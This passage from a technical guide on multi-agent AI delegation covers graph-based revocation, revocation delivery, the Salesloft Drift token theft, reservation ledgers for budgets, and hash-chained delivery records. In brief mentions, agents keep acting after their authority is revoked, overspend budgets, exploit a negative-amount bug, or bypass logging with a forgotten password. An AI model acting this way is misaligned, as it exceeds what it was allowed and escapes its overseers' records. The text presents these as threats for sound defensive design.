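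The number of calls is also only a rough measure of harm, because one call that exports the whole payment table does more damage than 150 calls that each look up one supplier. Limiting how much data one call may return could matter more to Alder than a faster list.

### Which other agents lose their authority

Now suppose that Alder withdraws Birch's grant altogether. It seems that Cedar should lose the authority it got from Birch. Cedar would still have a valid reason to read the payment table if Alder's auditor had separately asked it to clean the same table, with Alder's permission.

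VERA (Liu and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) is a method for working out who should lose authority in such cases. It treats agents as points and delegations as arrows between them. Each company signs the delegations it makes. The starting points, or roots, are the relying party's trust anchors, and no arrow may lead back to an earlier point. An agent has authority if at least one path of valid delegations leads to it from a root.

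Write G for the whole network, reach(G) for all the agents that a path from a root leads to, and e for the withdrawn delegation. The agents that lose all authority are

T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

The software lists every agent it can reach, deletes the delegation, lists the reachable agents again, and revokes any that are missing from the second list. An agent drops off the list exactly when every path to it used the deleted delegation. In the example, the first list is Alder, Birch, the auditor and Cedar. The second list is Alder, the auditor and Cedar after the arrow from Alder to Birch is deleted, so only Birch loses its authority.

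Simpler methods go wrong in two ways. The obvious method, cutting off Birch and everyone below it, also cuts off Cedar in the middle of valid work for the auditor. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation, and it reduces availability.

The opposite error, under-revocation, is a security failure. Suppose there is no auditor, so Cedar's only authority came through Birch. If Alder's software revokes only the agents in Alder's own records, it will revoke Birch but miss Cedar, which Alder never registered. A file server that demands the complete delegation chain would detect the withdrawal, because Alder's withdrawn grant is the first record in the chain, but a service that accepts a token from Cedar's own authorization server might not.

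#### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose Birch and the auditor both withdraw Cedar's authority at 11:00. If the software considers each withdrawal separately, it leaves Cedar authorised both times because it still counts the other party's grant. Combining the two results therefore revokes nobody, although Cedar no longer has any authority.

The software therefore has to delete the whole set of withdrawn delegations, R, from the network, G, before it recalculates which agents are still reachable. The agents that lose their authority are T(R, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ R). Handling withdrawals one at a time gives the same answer if each calculation starts from the network that the last one left. The answer can be wrong if two servers, or two threads of one program, both start from the original network.

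Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random networks. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Because the networks were artificial, this figure is a poor guide to how often companies would meet the problem. It is most likely to arise when somebody withdraws many grants at once in an emergency, such as a stolen key.

#### Does the second delegation cover the same permission?

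A second path should let an agent keep a permission only if the path grants that permission. The auditor may have let Cedar read only the address table, or let it read the payment table only until 10:30. In both cases there is an arrow from the auditor to Cedar, but Cedar should still lose access to the payment table at 11:00.

The proof in *VERA* covers agents that are reachable "for the relevant permission", and each recorded delegation includes the customer, the resource, the action and any constraints. Alder's software should therefore build a separate network for each permission, using only the delegations that allow it at that time, and run the formula on each network.

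The constraints should also include the task number. If the auditor's grant does cover the payment table, Cedar may keep reading it for the auditor, but it may not use that access to finish the cleaning for Birch, or charge Birch for doing so.

#### The replay of 500 traces

VERA also lets a relying party check a proof of the result without having the whole network. The company that made a delegation must sign the withdrawal. The proof shows a surviving path for every agent that keeps its authority. For each agent that loses it, the proof includes a signed list of all the delegations the agent had accepted, so that nobody can hide a surviving one. Checking the proof took about 0.46 seconds for a network of 2,000 agents. A relying party does this check when a revocation arrives and uses the stored result for later calls.

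The researchers took 25 combinations of a workflow and an input, built with the agent framework LangGraph, and ran each 20 times. This gave 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations across 20 simulated organisations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. The researchers then withdrew delegations one at a time and compared the methods:

| Method | Exact result in 1,960 withdrawals | Shared agents correctly kept, out of 320 |
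|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | 320 |
| Cut off everyone below | 35.7% | 0 |
| Cut off only agents in the organisation's own records | 49.0% | Not reported |

The last method failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost its authority. VERA's checker accepted all 500 valid proofs and rejected 760 tampered ones.

VERA's perfect score is expected, because its own formula defines the right answer. The useful result is how often the simpler methods differ from VERA, which depends on the workflows the researchers chose. Each of the 20 repetitions uses the same pattern of delegations, so the effective sample size is 25. The researchers also examined the code of 28 outside applications and extracted 47 workflow graphs, 31 of which had an agent with more than one source of authority. This is better evidence that shared agents are common, but it doesn't show how often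 anyone revokes their authority.

VERA's tests used recorded workflows with simulated withdrawals, and nobody has tested it on real revocations. The method also assumes that any one valid path is enough to keep an agent's authority. If Alder required both Birch and the auditor to approve Cedar's access, losing either approval should end it, but the formula would let it continue. VERA can calculate that Cedar should lose its authority, but it does not notify the servers that Cedar calls, so somebody still has to do that.

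### When a revocation counts as finished

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, an October 2026 preprint by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, covers how revocations are delivered. It divides a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. In the example, Birch withdraws Cedar's grant, and Alder runs several copies of its file server, each with its own gateway.

| Stage | What has happened |
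|---|---|
| C0 | Birch has recorded the withdrawal |
| C1 | Birch's server has queued a signed event |
| C2 | Alder's receiving server has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | Alder's receiving server has verified and stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and issued a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden call has taken effect at any gateway during an agreed period |

Liu and colleagues count a revocation as complete only when C0, C4 and C5 all hold, with C4 and C5 checked for each gateway. The middle stages show progress but not completion, because Birch would see the same evidence up to C3 whether every gateway had acted or one had not received the revocation and was still serving Cedar.

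C5 needs evidence from the place where the harm would occur, such as the database or the file store, because a faulty gateway can't be relied on to report its own mistakes. The companies must set the list of gateways, the calls to watch and the length of the period beforehand. A forbidden call that succeeds is still a violation, even if a receipt arrives later.

The main experiment ran on 16 rented servers with eight gateways. Keycloak, an open-source login server, pushed each revocation to two receivers, each of which passed it on to four gateways. The researchers then cut the link between the second receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every event, so Keycloak had no sign of the failure. Of the 225 calls, 112 were assigned to the four disconnected gateways, which admitted all of them, and every admitted call changed a file or a database. This happened in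 all 30 rounds, and again in all 30 on a second set of servers. When the link was intact, the gateways admitted no calls.

The 49.78% failure rate is the share of calls that the researchers had assigned to the disconnected gateways, not an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice. The experiment does show that a revocation can be acknowledged despite a complete failure to enforce it, but a single round would nearly have been enough to show that.

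A smaller test used an AI agent, running on gpt-4.1-mini, that chose its own next steps. The researchers revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the gateways enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls in 20 runs, all refused. When the revocation was stored but not enforced, the agent made 344 further calls, all admitted, and 145 of them changed data. It seems that an agent soon gives up when its calls are refused and otherwise keeps working. The agent completed its assigned task in only four of the 60 runs, so it isn't representative of capable agents.

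In these tests, polling did not recover events after a failed push. Once the second receiver had acknowledged an event, Keycloak treated it as delivered and no longer made it available for polling. Alder and Birch should therefore have the sender keep each event available until the gateways' receipts arrive, or publish a list that Alder's gateways can read directly.

Between companies, C4 and C5 also depend on honest reporting. Birch can't see Alder's gateways, so if Alder forgets to list one, the revocation will look complete while that gateway stays open. Liu and colleagues' verdict software treats the records it receives as accurate. In this example, Alder has good reason to be careful because the revocation protects its own files, but it would have less reason if the files belonged to someone else.

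### The Salesloft Drift token theft

In August 2025, intruders used stolen tokens to take data from hundreds of companies through Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for business websites. Many customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, a platform for customer records, so Drift held OAuth tokens that gave access to those accounts.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the security firm Mandiant found that the intruders were in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected, and that the stolen tokens included the longer-lived refresh tokens.

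The thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat analysts (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and access keys to other systems. On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Most of those 12 days passed before anyone had decided to revoke the tokens, and a faster channel for revocation would not have shortened that part of the delay.

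Customers found out later still. In a notice on 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention any theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, heard on 23 August that the intruders had used its connection. By 25 August it had itself disabled Drift's user account and revoked the associated client identifier and secrets.

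The intruders had been in Cloudflare's Salesforce account on and off since 12 August. On 17 August, they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Even if Cloudflare had revoked the token as the export began, a revocation list refreshed every five minutes could have been too slow to stop it. A limit on bulk exports, or a rule that Drift's tokens work only from Drift's own network addresses, would have been more likely to stop it.

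The first revocation also missed some tokens. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the thieves had also taken the tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. It now told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

Companies then began to cut off connections they could not prove were unsafe. Salesforce disabled the Drift connection at 04:09 UTC on 28 August and all of Salesloft's other connections later that day, according to its *Security Advisory* (2025). It restored the others on 7 September. Salesloft had reported no sign of malicious activity in its main product, so customers of that product lost their Salesforce connection for ten days as a precaution. This deliberate over-revocation was reasonable while nobody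 knew how far the intruders had got.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September. By then it had replaced the client keys it managed centrally, which invalidated the affected OAuth tokens. Some customers had instead connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are long-lived passwords for programs. Salesloft couldn't cancel those keys, so each customer had to cancel their own at the other service.

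No one could revoke the copied data either. Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases and found 104 of its own API tokens in text that customers might have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all between 26 and 29 August, at least nine days after the theft, and found no sign that anyone had used them.

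## Reserving a budget before work begins

Agents can spend more than the principal allowed even when the delegation chain is genuine, current and properly narrowed at every step. Suppose Birch's agent splits the supplier report between two sub-agents and gives each a signed record with a limit of $400. Both records pass the subset test because their limits are no higher than the $400 in Alder's own record. Each sub-agent checks the budget, sees $400 free and spends $250. Each has stayed within its own limit, but together they have spent $500, which is $100 more than Alder allowed.

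The subset test only compares ceilings and does not track combined spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026, preprint) points out that two agents can hold copies of the same narrow permission without widening it, but only one of them can spend the last dollar. AIP's spending ceiling has the same gap because it applies to each token separately, so the software that runs the agents has to add up the total.

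Birch could give the sub-agents $200 each instead. *Agent Contracts*, a workshop paper by Ye and Tan (2026), requires that the budgets a parent hands out add up to no more than its own. This prevents the $500, but fixed shares can waste money. If one sub-agent needs $250 and the other $50, the first has to stop at $200, even though the whole job would have cost only $300.

A shared budget wastes less, but it is easily overspent when several agents work at once. In *Token Budgets*, a single-author preprint, Khan (2026) ran three agents on a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent checked the budget, called a language model and then recorded the cost. A call cost 23 units, so the budget covered two calls. In all 30 trials, all three agents checked the budget before any had recorded a cost, so all three calls went ahead and cost 69 units in total. When Khan made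 each agent reserve 31 units before its call, and let only one reserve at a time, none of the 30 trials went over the limit. The trials were almost identical, so they demonstrate the fault and the fix but don't show how often the fault occurs in practice.

### Reserve, use, record, release

A reservation is an amount set aside for a task, which nothing else can spend until somebody uses or releases it. The ledger that records it has three totals: spent, reserved and free. Each piece of work goes through these steps:

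1. Reserve. Before the work starts, the agent asks for the most it could cost. The ledger checks that this much is free and sets it aside in one atomic (indivisible) operation, so no other request can slip in between the check and the deduction.
2. Use. The agent or subcontractor does the work and charges it to that reservation only.
3. Record. The ledger enters the actual cost as spent.
4. Release. Whatever remains of the reservation becomes free again.
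5. Expire. If nobody starts the work by an agreed time, the whole reservation becomes free.

With such a ledger, reserving $250 for the first sub-agent leaves $150 free. The ledger rejects the second sub-agent's request for $250, and that sub-agent can ask for $150 or wait.

Write S, R and F for the amounts spent, reserved and free, and L for the limit. After every step,

S + R + F = L

A reservation of r changes this to S + (R + r) + (F − r). Recording an actual cost of a and releasing the rest gives (S + a) + (R − r) + (F + r − a). Both sums still equal L. As long as F never falls below zero and no cost exceeds its reservation, S can't exceed L.

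The equation can hold even if the ledger is faulty. A request to reserve −$50 would leave the sum at L but raise the free amount by $50. *Concordat* (2026), a preprint about a programming tool for agents, reports a similar bug in an early version of the tool, which let an agent raise its allowance by handing a negative amount to another agent. The ledger should therefore reject negative amounts.

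A balanced ledger can also miss spending. If Birch's agent has a company card that the ledger doesn't cover, the three totals will add up to $400 whatever the agent buys with the card. Zhu and Wang therefore require that every payment go through a gateway that checks for a reservation, and that the agent have no other way to pay.

### The ledger at 12:30

Alder sets the $400 aside at 09:00. Birch's agent reserves $120 for Cedar before Cedar starts.

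| Time | Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Alder sets the budget aside | $0 | $0 | $400 |
| Soon after | Birch reserves Cedar's maximum | $0 | $120 | $280 |
| 12:30 | Birch's agent has spent $150 on its own part | $150 | $120 | $130 |
| 12:30 | Birch closes Cedar's part at $90 | $240 | $0 | $160 |

Cedar has charged $90 by 12:30. Closing its part moves the $90 to spent and releases the other $30, which leaves $160 free.

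Without the reservation, the ledger would have shown $250 free just before the closing. Birch's agent could have bought a $200 dataset, and Cedar's $90 would then have brought the total to $440.

Birch shouldn't release the $30 on its own, because Cedar may still have a charge on the way. Cedar should first sign a statement that $90 is its final amount. The ledger can then refuse any later charge.

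It is safer for the reservation to expire only if Cedar hasn't accepted the task by a set time, such as 10:00. Once Cedar has accepted, the money should stay reserved until the two companies close the job. If the reservation expired at Cedar's 14:00 deadline instead, Cedar could deliver at 13:58 and find no money left when its charge arrived at 14:03.

### Who keeps the ledger

Each company could abuse a ledger that it alone controls. Alder could cancel Cedar's reservation after Cedar has done the work. Birch could promise the same $120 to three subcontractors, and each would hold a genuine signed promise. If Alder, Birch and Cedar each kept their own ledger, their balances could differ.

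The safest choice is a payment provider that all of them accept. It would hold the $400 on Alder's signed instruction and set aside $120 of it on Birch's. It would then send Cedar a signed confirmation, and it wouldn't release the money unless Cedar agreed or the agreed expiry had passed. Transferring the money is a separate step. Because the provider holds real funds, Cedar is also protected against an empty account, which an entry in Alder's own books would not do.

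The provider charges a fee, and it sees who works for whom and at what price. For a $120 job, Cedar may prefer to accept the risk and rely on Birch's promise to pay. A cheaper compromise is for Alder to keep the ledger and sign every entry, with each entry containing a hash of the previous one. If Alder reserved the money and then cancelled the reservation, Cedar could prove it, but would still have to get Alder to pay.

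Cryptography doesn't remove the need to trust whoever keeps the ledger. Zhu and Wang allow for malicious agents, lost messages and crashed machines, but assume the ledger and the payment gateway are honest. In their design, the language model can propose spending but can't create, settle or refund a budget itself.

A single ledger also has to be reachable. If it had two copies and the connection between them failed, each copy might approve a charge against the same last dollar. Zhu and Wang prove that no design can keep a shared dollar spendable on both sides of a broken connection without risking a double spend. The provider can avoid this problem by dividing the money beforehand. If it moves $120 into a balance that only Cedar can charge, Cedar can keep spending while the main ledger is down, though Birch can't take back any unspent money until the connection returns.

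### The reservation ledger in *Provable Authority*

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial version of such a ledger. Its authors are executives of ChainIT, the company that offers the ledger, and they released the paper first as a vendor white paper and then as a preprint.

In their main example, a finance director lets an agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month. Both limits are necessary because the transaction limit alone would allow any number of $5,000 payments. The monthly limit blocks the sixth such payment in a month.

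When a $3,800 invoice arrives, the agent proposes a payment. The control software checks the proposal against the director's grant and computes a hash of the payment details, including the amount, the payee and the account. It then reserves $3,800 and issues a credential that works only once, for this payment, and expires within seconds or minutes. The component that sends payments to the bank computes the hash again from the actual payment instruction. If somebody has changed the account number in the meantime, the hashes differ and the payment doesn't go out.

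Later in the month, two $4,000 proposals arrive together when $5,000 is left. Either would fit on its own, but not both. The ledger handles them one at a time, reserving money for one and rejecting the other.

The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, which two people must approve. The system reserves the money provisionally before it asks them, so nothing else can spend it while they decide. After they approve, the system checks the policy again and confirms the reservation.

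Blackburn and colleagues report no tests or measurements of the design. They give no figures for speed, behaviour under many simultaneous requests, or recovery after a crash. The example payments come from a story about an invented company, so the paper describes a design but provides no evidence that the product works. It lists remaining risks, including a compromise of ChainIT's own infrastructure and a fraudster deceiving an authorised person.

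Zhu and Wang tested their protocol by having software search the possible sequences of events in small models, and by deliberately crashing two processes that stored their ledgers in SQLite, a small database. The limit held in every sequence they tried. The tests also detected a version they had deliberately broken by making it refund reservations after a timeout. They tested the protocol only in a laboratory setting, without live language models or real payment services.

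### Lost messages and repeated requests

The example shows why a timeout refund is a fault. Suppose that at 12:30 Birch has heard nothing from Cedar for an hour, assumes that Cedar has crashed and releases the $120. Birch's agent now sees $250 free and spends it all. Cedar's delayed charge of $90 then arrives and brings the total to $490.

However long Birch waits, it can't tell whether Cedar never started the work or is just late replying, so waiting longer wouldn't make the refund safe. A reservation may therefore expire automatically only if Birch has never sent the work out.

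Zhu and Wang put money for work with an unknown outcome into a separate category, "quarantined". Their full equation has six parts:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

"In transit" is money on its way from one ledger to another, and "committed" is money spent. Quarantined money can become available again if the receiver signs a statement that it never accepted the request and will refuse it if it arrives later. If the receiver confirms a charge, that amount becomes committed. If nobody can find out what happened, the money is forfeited, which means the task can never spend it, even though it may still be in Alder's account.

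*Agent libOS* (2026), a preprint about a runtime system for agents, describes a simpler rule. The system releases the reservation if it can establish that the operation never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. Both designs may leave part of the budget unused to reduce the risk of spending it twice. This trade-off is sensible when payments are irreversible.

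A lost release message does less harm. If Cedar's final statement never reaches the ledger, $30 stays reserved and Birch's agent can spend only $130 instead of $160. Cedar can send the statement again, but both copies may arrive, and a ledger that processes both would release $60. Each message therefore needs an identifier, called an idempotency key, so that the ledger can detect the second copy and return its original response instead of releasing another $30.

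Requests for work need a key too, since A2A doesn't oblige agents to detect duplicates. The key helps only if a retry reuses it. If Birch's software generates a new key for each attempt, Cedar will treat each one as a separate order. Zhu and Wang therefore tie each key to one reservation, one receiver, one exact action and one maximum charge. Blackburn and colleagues, like Reece, forbid blindly retrying a payment whose outcome is unknown.

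Some retries do real work that costs money, and agents can repeat them for a long time. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of budget overruns from 21 open-source projects. The largest loss was about $2,150. A wider set of 110 entries also includes missing features and requests for them. Retry loops were the largest group in that set, with 27 entries, and 11 entries involved agents that delegated work in parallel. Two raters agreed only moderately on how to group the entries. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the collection shows that overruns recur but not how common they are.

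### Estimates that are too high or too low

An agent has to reserve money before it knows the cost, and a cautious estimate can block work that the budget would have covered. In Khan's trial with reservations, the limit was 60 units, and each agent asked for 31 for a call that cost 23. Two reservations would have come to 62, so only one call went ahead, although two calls would have cost 46.

Over 5,190 model calls, Khan's default method reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and a mean of 6.2 times. If Birch's agent reserved 6.2 times the cost of a $25 analysis, it would need $155, and the ledger would refuse the reservation at 12:30 because only $130 would be free. An estimator that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1 times. Counting the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) with the provider's own counter removed nearly all of the excess but added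 about one to two seconds to each call.

Birch can also reserve Cedar's money in parts, for instance $40 at a time. This keeps more of the budget free, but Cedar might finish a third of the cleaning and find that the rest of the money is no longer available. Cedar would reasonably want the full $120 set aside before it starts. It also helps to limit how much one sub-agent can reserve, since a faulty agent can stop all the others by reserving the whole budget and spending nothing.

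Low estimates cause overruns, which many systems detect late. Khan tested five common ways of limiting an agent caught in a retry loop, and all five overspent in all 30 runs. Some counted steps instead of dollars, and the others checked the cost only after each call. Reserving the budget before the call prevented overspending in every run. In a separate test with other models, step limits let spending reach as much as 1,395% of the budget. Khan's own software did best, but a simple Python counter matched it when a single agent used the same estimates, so most of the benefit came from checking before the call.

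Ye and Tan ran a three-agent research task 50 times, and the budgets allotted to the agents never added up to more than the total. An agent could still use more than it was allotted. In one run, an agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor measured a model call's token use only after the call had finished.

A hard limit on model costs needs an upper bound on the cost of each call. The agent can count the input tokens, set a maximum output length and reserve enough money for both. This fails with models that reason before they answer, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends the provider's controls on reasoning as the main safeguard.

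Cedar's work is easier to limit because Cedar agreed to a maximum of $120. If the cleaning costs Cedar $140, the ledger still rejects any charge above the maximum, and Cedar bears the difference unless it asked for more beforehand. Birch has no such protection from its own model provider's charges. If a late bill shows that Birch's agent spent $170 instead of $150, the ledger must record the true figure, and the free amount falls from $160 to $140. Ye and Tan suggest holding back 10–15% of a budget for surprises, which would be $40 to $60 here.

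### Tokens, computing time, quotas and human review

Agents also use resources that the $400 doesn't measure. The examples in *Agent Contracts* include 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and 10 rounds of revision. The same procedure works for each resource, with its own ledger line and equation. Zhu and Wang forbid exchanges between the lines unless somebody has authorised a conversion, so an agent with money left can't use it to exceed its call limit.

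Releasing a reservation gives back only what nobody has used yet, and for some resources even the unused part disappears with time:

| Resource | What the agent reserves | What it can give back | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | The input plus the maximum output | Tokens the model never processed | Tokens behind a useless answer |
| Computing time | The longest expected run | Time still to come, if the provider accepts an early return | Time that has passed, even if the machine stood idle |
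| Request quota | A number of calls | Calls it never sent, until the quota resets | Calls it sent, often including failed ones |
| Human review time | A slot in someone's day | A slot it cancels early enough for other work | Time spent reading, or a slot it cancels late |

A provider may choose to refund a failed call or an interrupted run, so Birch should read the provider's terms before recording a refund in the ledger.

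The agent should reserve everything a step needs in a single operation. Suppose one sub-agent holds the last of the computing time and waits for a reviewer, while another has booked the reviewer and waits for computing time. Neither can continue, and both reservations block the rest of the job. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026), a preprint, gives each agent a budget with six limits. Before any model call, it checks that the sub-agents' budgets fit within their parent's on all six. Retries draw on the same parent budget. *Concordat* adds that a sub-agent must have a limit wherever its parent has one. Otherwise, a limit that somebody forgot to fill in could become unlimited permission.

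Some resources can serve only one task at a time. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) discusses agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It recommends that the software mark an instrument as unavailable while it is in use and reject further commands, so that the agent in effect reserves the whole instrument.

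The time of Alder's finance manager is a similar case, though *Agent Contracts* doesn't list human attention among its resources. If the manager has 30 minutes for the supplier report and each approval takes five, the agents can ask for six approvals. An agent that expects to need one at 13:00 should book it in the morning and cancel as soon as it finds the approval is unnecessary. If it cancels at 12:00, the manager can use the five minutes for another task, but if it cancels at 12:58, they are probably lost.

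## Recording tasks and delivered results

When Birch closed Cedar's part of the budget at 12:30, the ledger recorded $90 as spent, but not what Cedar had delivered or whether Birch had accepted it. A2A has no state for acceptance either, so each company has to keep its own record of the task, and the two records must have enough in common for somebody to match them later.

### What both companies write down

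| Entry | For the cleaning task | What it settles later |
|---|---|---|
| Shared job number | One number for the supplier report and every task under it | Which of Birch's records belong with which of Cedar's |
| Agreed request | Birch's exact message and the version of the payment table | What Cedar took on, and for which data |
| Acceptance criteria | The tests that the dataset has to pass | Whether a rejection is fair |
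| Delegation relied on | Hashes of Alder's grant and Birch's grant | Why Cedar thought it could read the table |
| Changes of state | Each change, with its time and a signature | Who was waiting for whom |
| Artifact | Hash and size of the cleaned file | Which file Cedar delivered |
| Decision | Accepted or rejected, with the test results | Whether Birch was satisfied |

A job number alone is an unreliable link, because Birch's agent could reuse one from another job by mistake. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), the proposed design with the "policy_expired" error, adds a second link. The calling agent creates a trace number, and the receiving company computes a hash of the request it received. If both companies are honest, the number and the hash lead to the same pair of records, so a mismatch is a warning. The trace number should be part of the request, because otherwise two identical orders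 would have the same hash.

The criteria should be tests that software can run. Suppose the payment table has 20,000 rows, and Birch and Cedar agree on four tests before the work starts:

- Every row has a supplier code from Alder's list.
- All dates have the same format.
- No payment appears twice.
- Cedar lists every row it removed, and the delivered and removed rows together match the original in number and in total amount.

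The results should show which tests passed, which failed and which Birch didn't run. If Birch ran only three tests, a record of just "no failures" would be misleading. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about agents that change engineering designs within one company, separates whether the evidence is complete from the verdict. In one of its fluid-flow simulations, the evidence was complete and the design failed.

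Wang and colleagues also want an agent handing over a design to list the actual changes and any unresolved observations. Cedar might note that 12 suppliers changed their names during the year and that it couldn't confirm they were the same companies. Birch's agent could then treat their payment histories with care.

### Cedar's delivery, step by step

1. Hash. At 12:10, Cedar's agent computes the SHA-256 hash of the finished file, a code of 64 characters.
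2. Sign. It writes a delivery statement with the job number, the hashes of the request, the criteria and the delegation records, the version of the original table, the file's hash and the time. It signs the statement with the key that Birch's grant names.
3. Send. It sends Birch the file and the statement as A2A artifacts.
4. Verify. Birch's agent checks the signature, hashes the file it received and compares the two hashes. At 12:11, it signs an acknowledgement that the file has arrived.
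5. Test. The file has 19,600 rows, and Cedar's list of removed rows contains 400 duplicates, which makes 20,000. The amounts also add up, and the other three tests pass.
6. Countersign. At 12:25, Birch's agent signs a decision that contains the hash of Cedar's statement, the test results and the word "accepted", and sends it to Cedar.

Cedar's statement and Birch's decision together form the delivery record, and each company keeps both. The acknowledgement at 12:11 is separate because Birch may need hours or days to test a large file, and Cedar may need to prove in the meantime that it met the 14:00 deadline.

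If 35 rows had no supplier code, Birch would sign a rejection that named the failed test and the rows. Cedar's corrected file would have a new hash and need a new statement, and the first statement would stay in the record. The corrected file would also need a new A2A task if Cedar's agent had already marked the first task as completed. The two companies could avoid needing a second task by agreeing that Cedar's agent leaves the first in the "input required" state until Birch accepts or rejects the file.

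Cedar takes a risk in this procedure because it hands over the file before Birch has signed anything. Cedar could send the file encrypted and release the key only after Birch acknowledges receipt. This secures the acknowledgement but not the acceptance, since Birch can't test the file until it has the key. The companies therefore have to agree beforehand what it means if Birch never answers.

### What the hash proves

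If the hash of Birch's file matches the one in Cedar's statement, somebody with Cedar's key signed for exactly those bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so Birch can't alter a row later and blame Cedar, and Cedar can't claim that it sent a different file. Birch has to keep the file exactly as it arrived, because opening it in a spreadsheet and saving it again can change the bytes even if the payments stay the same.

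The hash doesn't show that the data are correct. Suppose Cedar's agent confuses two suppliers with similar names and assigns one company's late payments to the other. The file still passes all four tests, because both supplier codes are on Alder's list and the totals match. The report may then describe a healthy supplier as close to bankruptcy. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in design software, where an agent saves a file successfully but the dimension it was supposed to change is still 1.5 mm.

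A test can also miss an error if it relies on a figure that contains the same error. Birch should therefore check the file against a total it computes from Alder's original table, rather than one that Cedar supplied.

The hash also doesn't show that Cedar obtained the data lawfully. Cedar might have filled in missing addresses from a commercial database that it had no licence to copy. The delegation records show what Cedar was allowed to read from Alder, and Alder's file server can log what it did read, but neither covers data from elsewhere. Birch can ask Cedar to sign a list of its sources, which would make Cedar answerable for the list but wouldn't guarantee that it is true.

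Birch should list the hash of the cleaned dataset as an input when it delivers the report. Alder can then trace a doubtful rating from the report to the dataset, and from there to Cedar's statement and the original table.

### Making separate logs hard to rewrite

Each company can link its log entries in a hash chain. If eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function, the code for that entry is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

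If Cedar changes entry 3 in a log of 50 entries, every code from h₃ to h₅₀ changes. But Cedar owns the log and could recompute all 48 codes almost instantly. Signing each entry doesn't prevent this, since Cedar can also sign the new version. The chain is useful only when somebody else has a copy of a later code.

Birch and Cedar can therefore exchange checkpoints. When Birch accepts the dataset at 12:25, each company signs the latest code in its own log and sends it to the other. If Cedar later changes an earlier entry, its log will no longer produce the code that Birch holds. Cedar can still rewrite entries added since the last checkpoint, so exchanging checkpoints every 15 minutes would limit undetected changes to the last 15 minutes of entries.

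Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, warns that a chain alone doesn't reveal whether Cedar has dropped the latest entries or shown Birch and Alder different versions of its log. A transparency log, an append-only record that an outside organisation runs for many users, makes both harder to hide. It combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry is in a log of n entries, the operator supplies about log₂ n hashes, or about 20 for a million entries. Independent witnesses can sign the single remaining hash so that the operator can't easily show different users different logs.

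Transparency logs are the most mature way to record tasks and delivered results. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) reports that an architecture for these logs (RFC 9943) and a format for their proofs (RFC 9942) were published in June 2026. Three individual drafts adapt the architecture to agents' actions.

Links between records show their order but not when they were written. In Microsoft's design, each company's record contains the hash of the other's, if available. Cedar couldn't have known the hash of Birch's request before the request existed, so it must have written its record afterwards, but it could still enter a false time. Nelson requires a timestamp from an independent authority. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) uses the time at which the transparency log added the entry, so that a thief who steals a company's key can't sign a record and backdate it to before the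 theft.

Whoever joins the logs also needs a rule for contradictory records. The monitor in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, by Liu and colleagues, counts an identical duplicate once and rejects a record that conflicts with an earlier one. It handled all 14 fault cases they prepared. For a delivery, the investigator should keep both conflicting records, because the contradiction is worth knowing about, for example if Birch signed "accepted" at 12:25 and "rejected" at 14:00.

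### When one company stays silent or two collude

If Cedar's agent copies the payment table to another server and logs nothing, Cedar's hash chain will still be intact. Pidlisnyi does not allow record-checking software to treat a missing record as proof that an agent used no other route. An agent could, for example, use a staff password that people had forgotten about to bypass the point where records are made.

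The best remedy is a record from another party to the exchange. Alder's file server can log Cedar's download whether or not Cedar does. Figuera's Sello protocol uses this principle. The service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The token issuer signs the agent's access token, which contains the owner's public key, so a dishonest agent can't redirect the receipt. If the token that Birch's agent used at Cedar contained Alder's key, Alder could find Cedar's receipt even if Birch had never mentioned Cedar.

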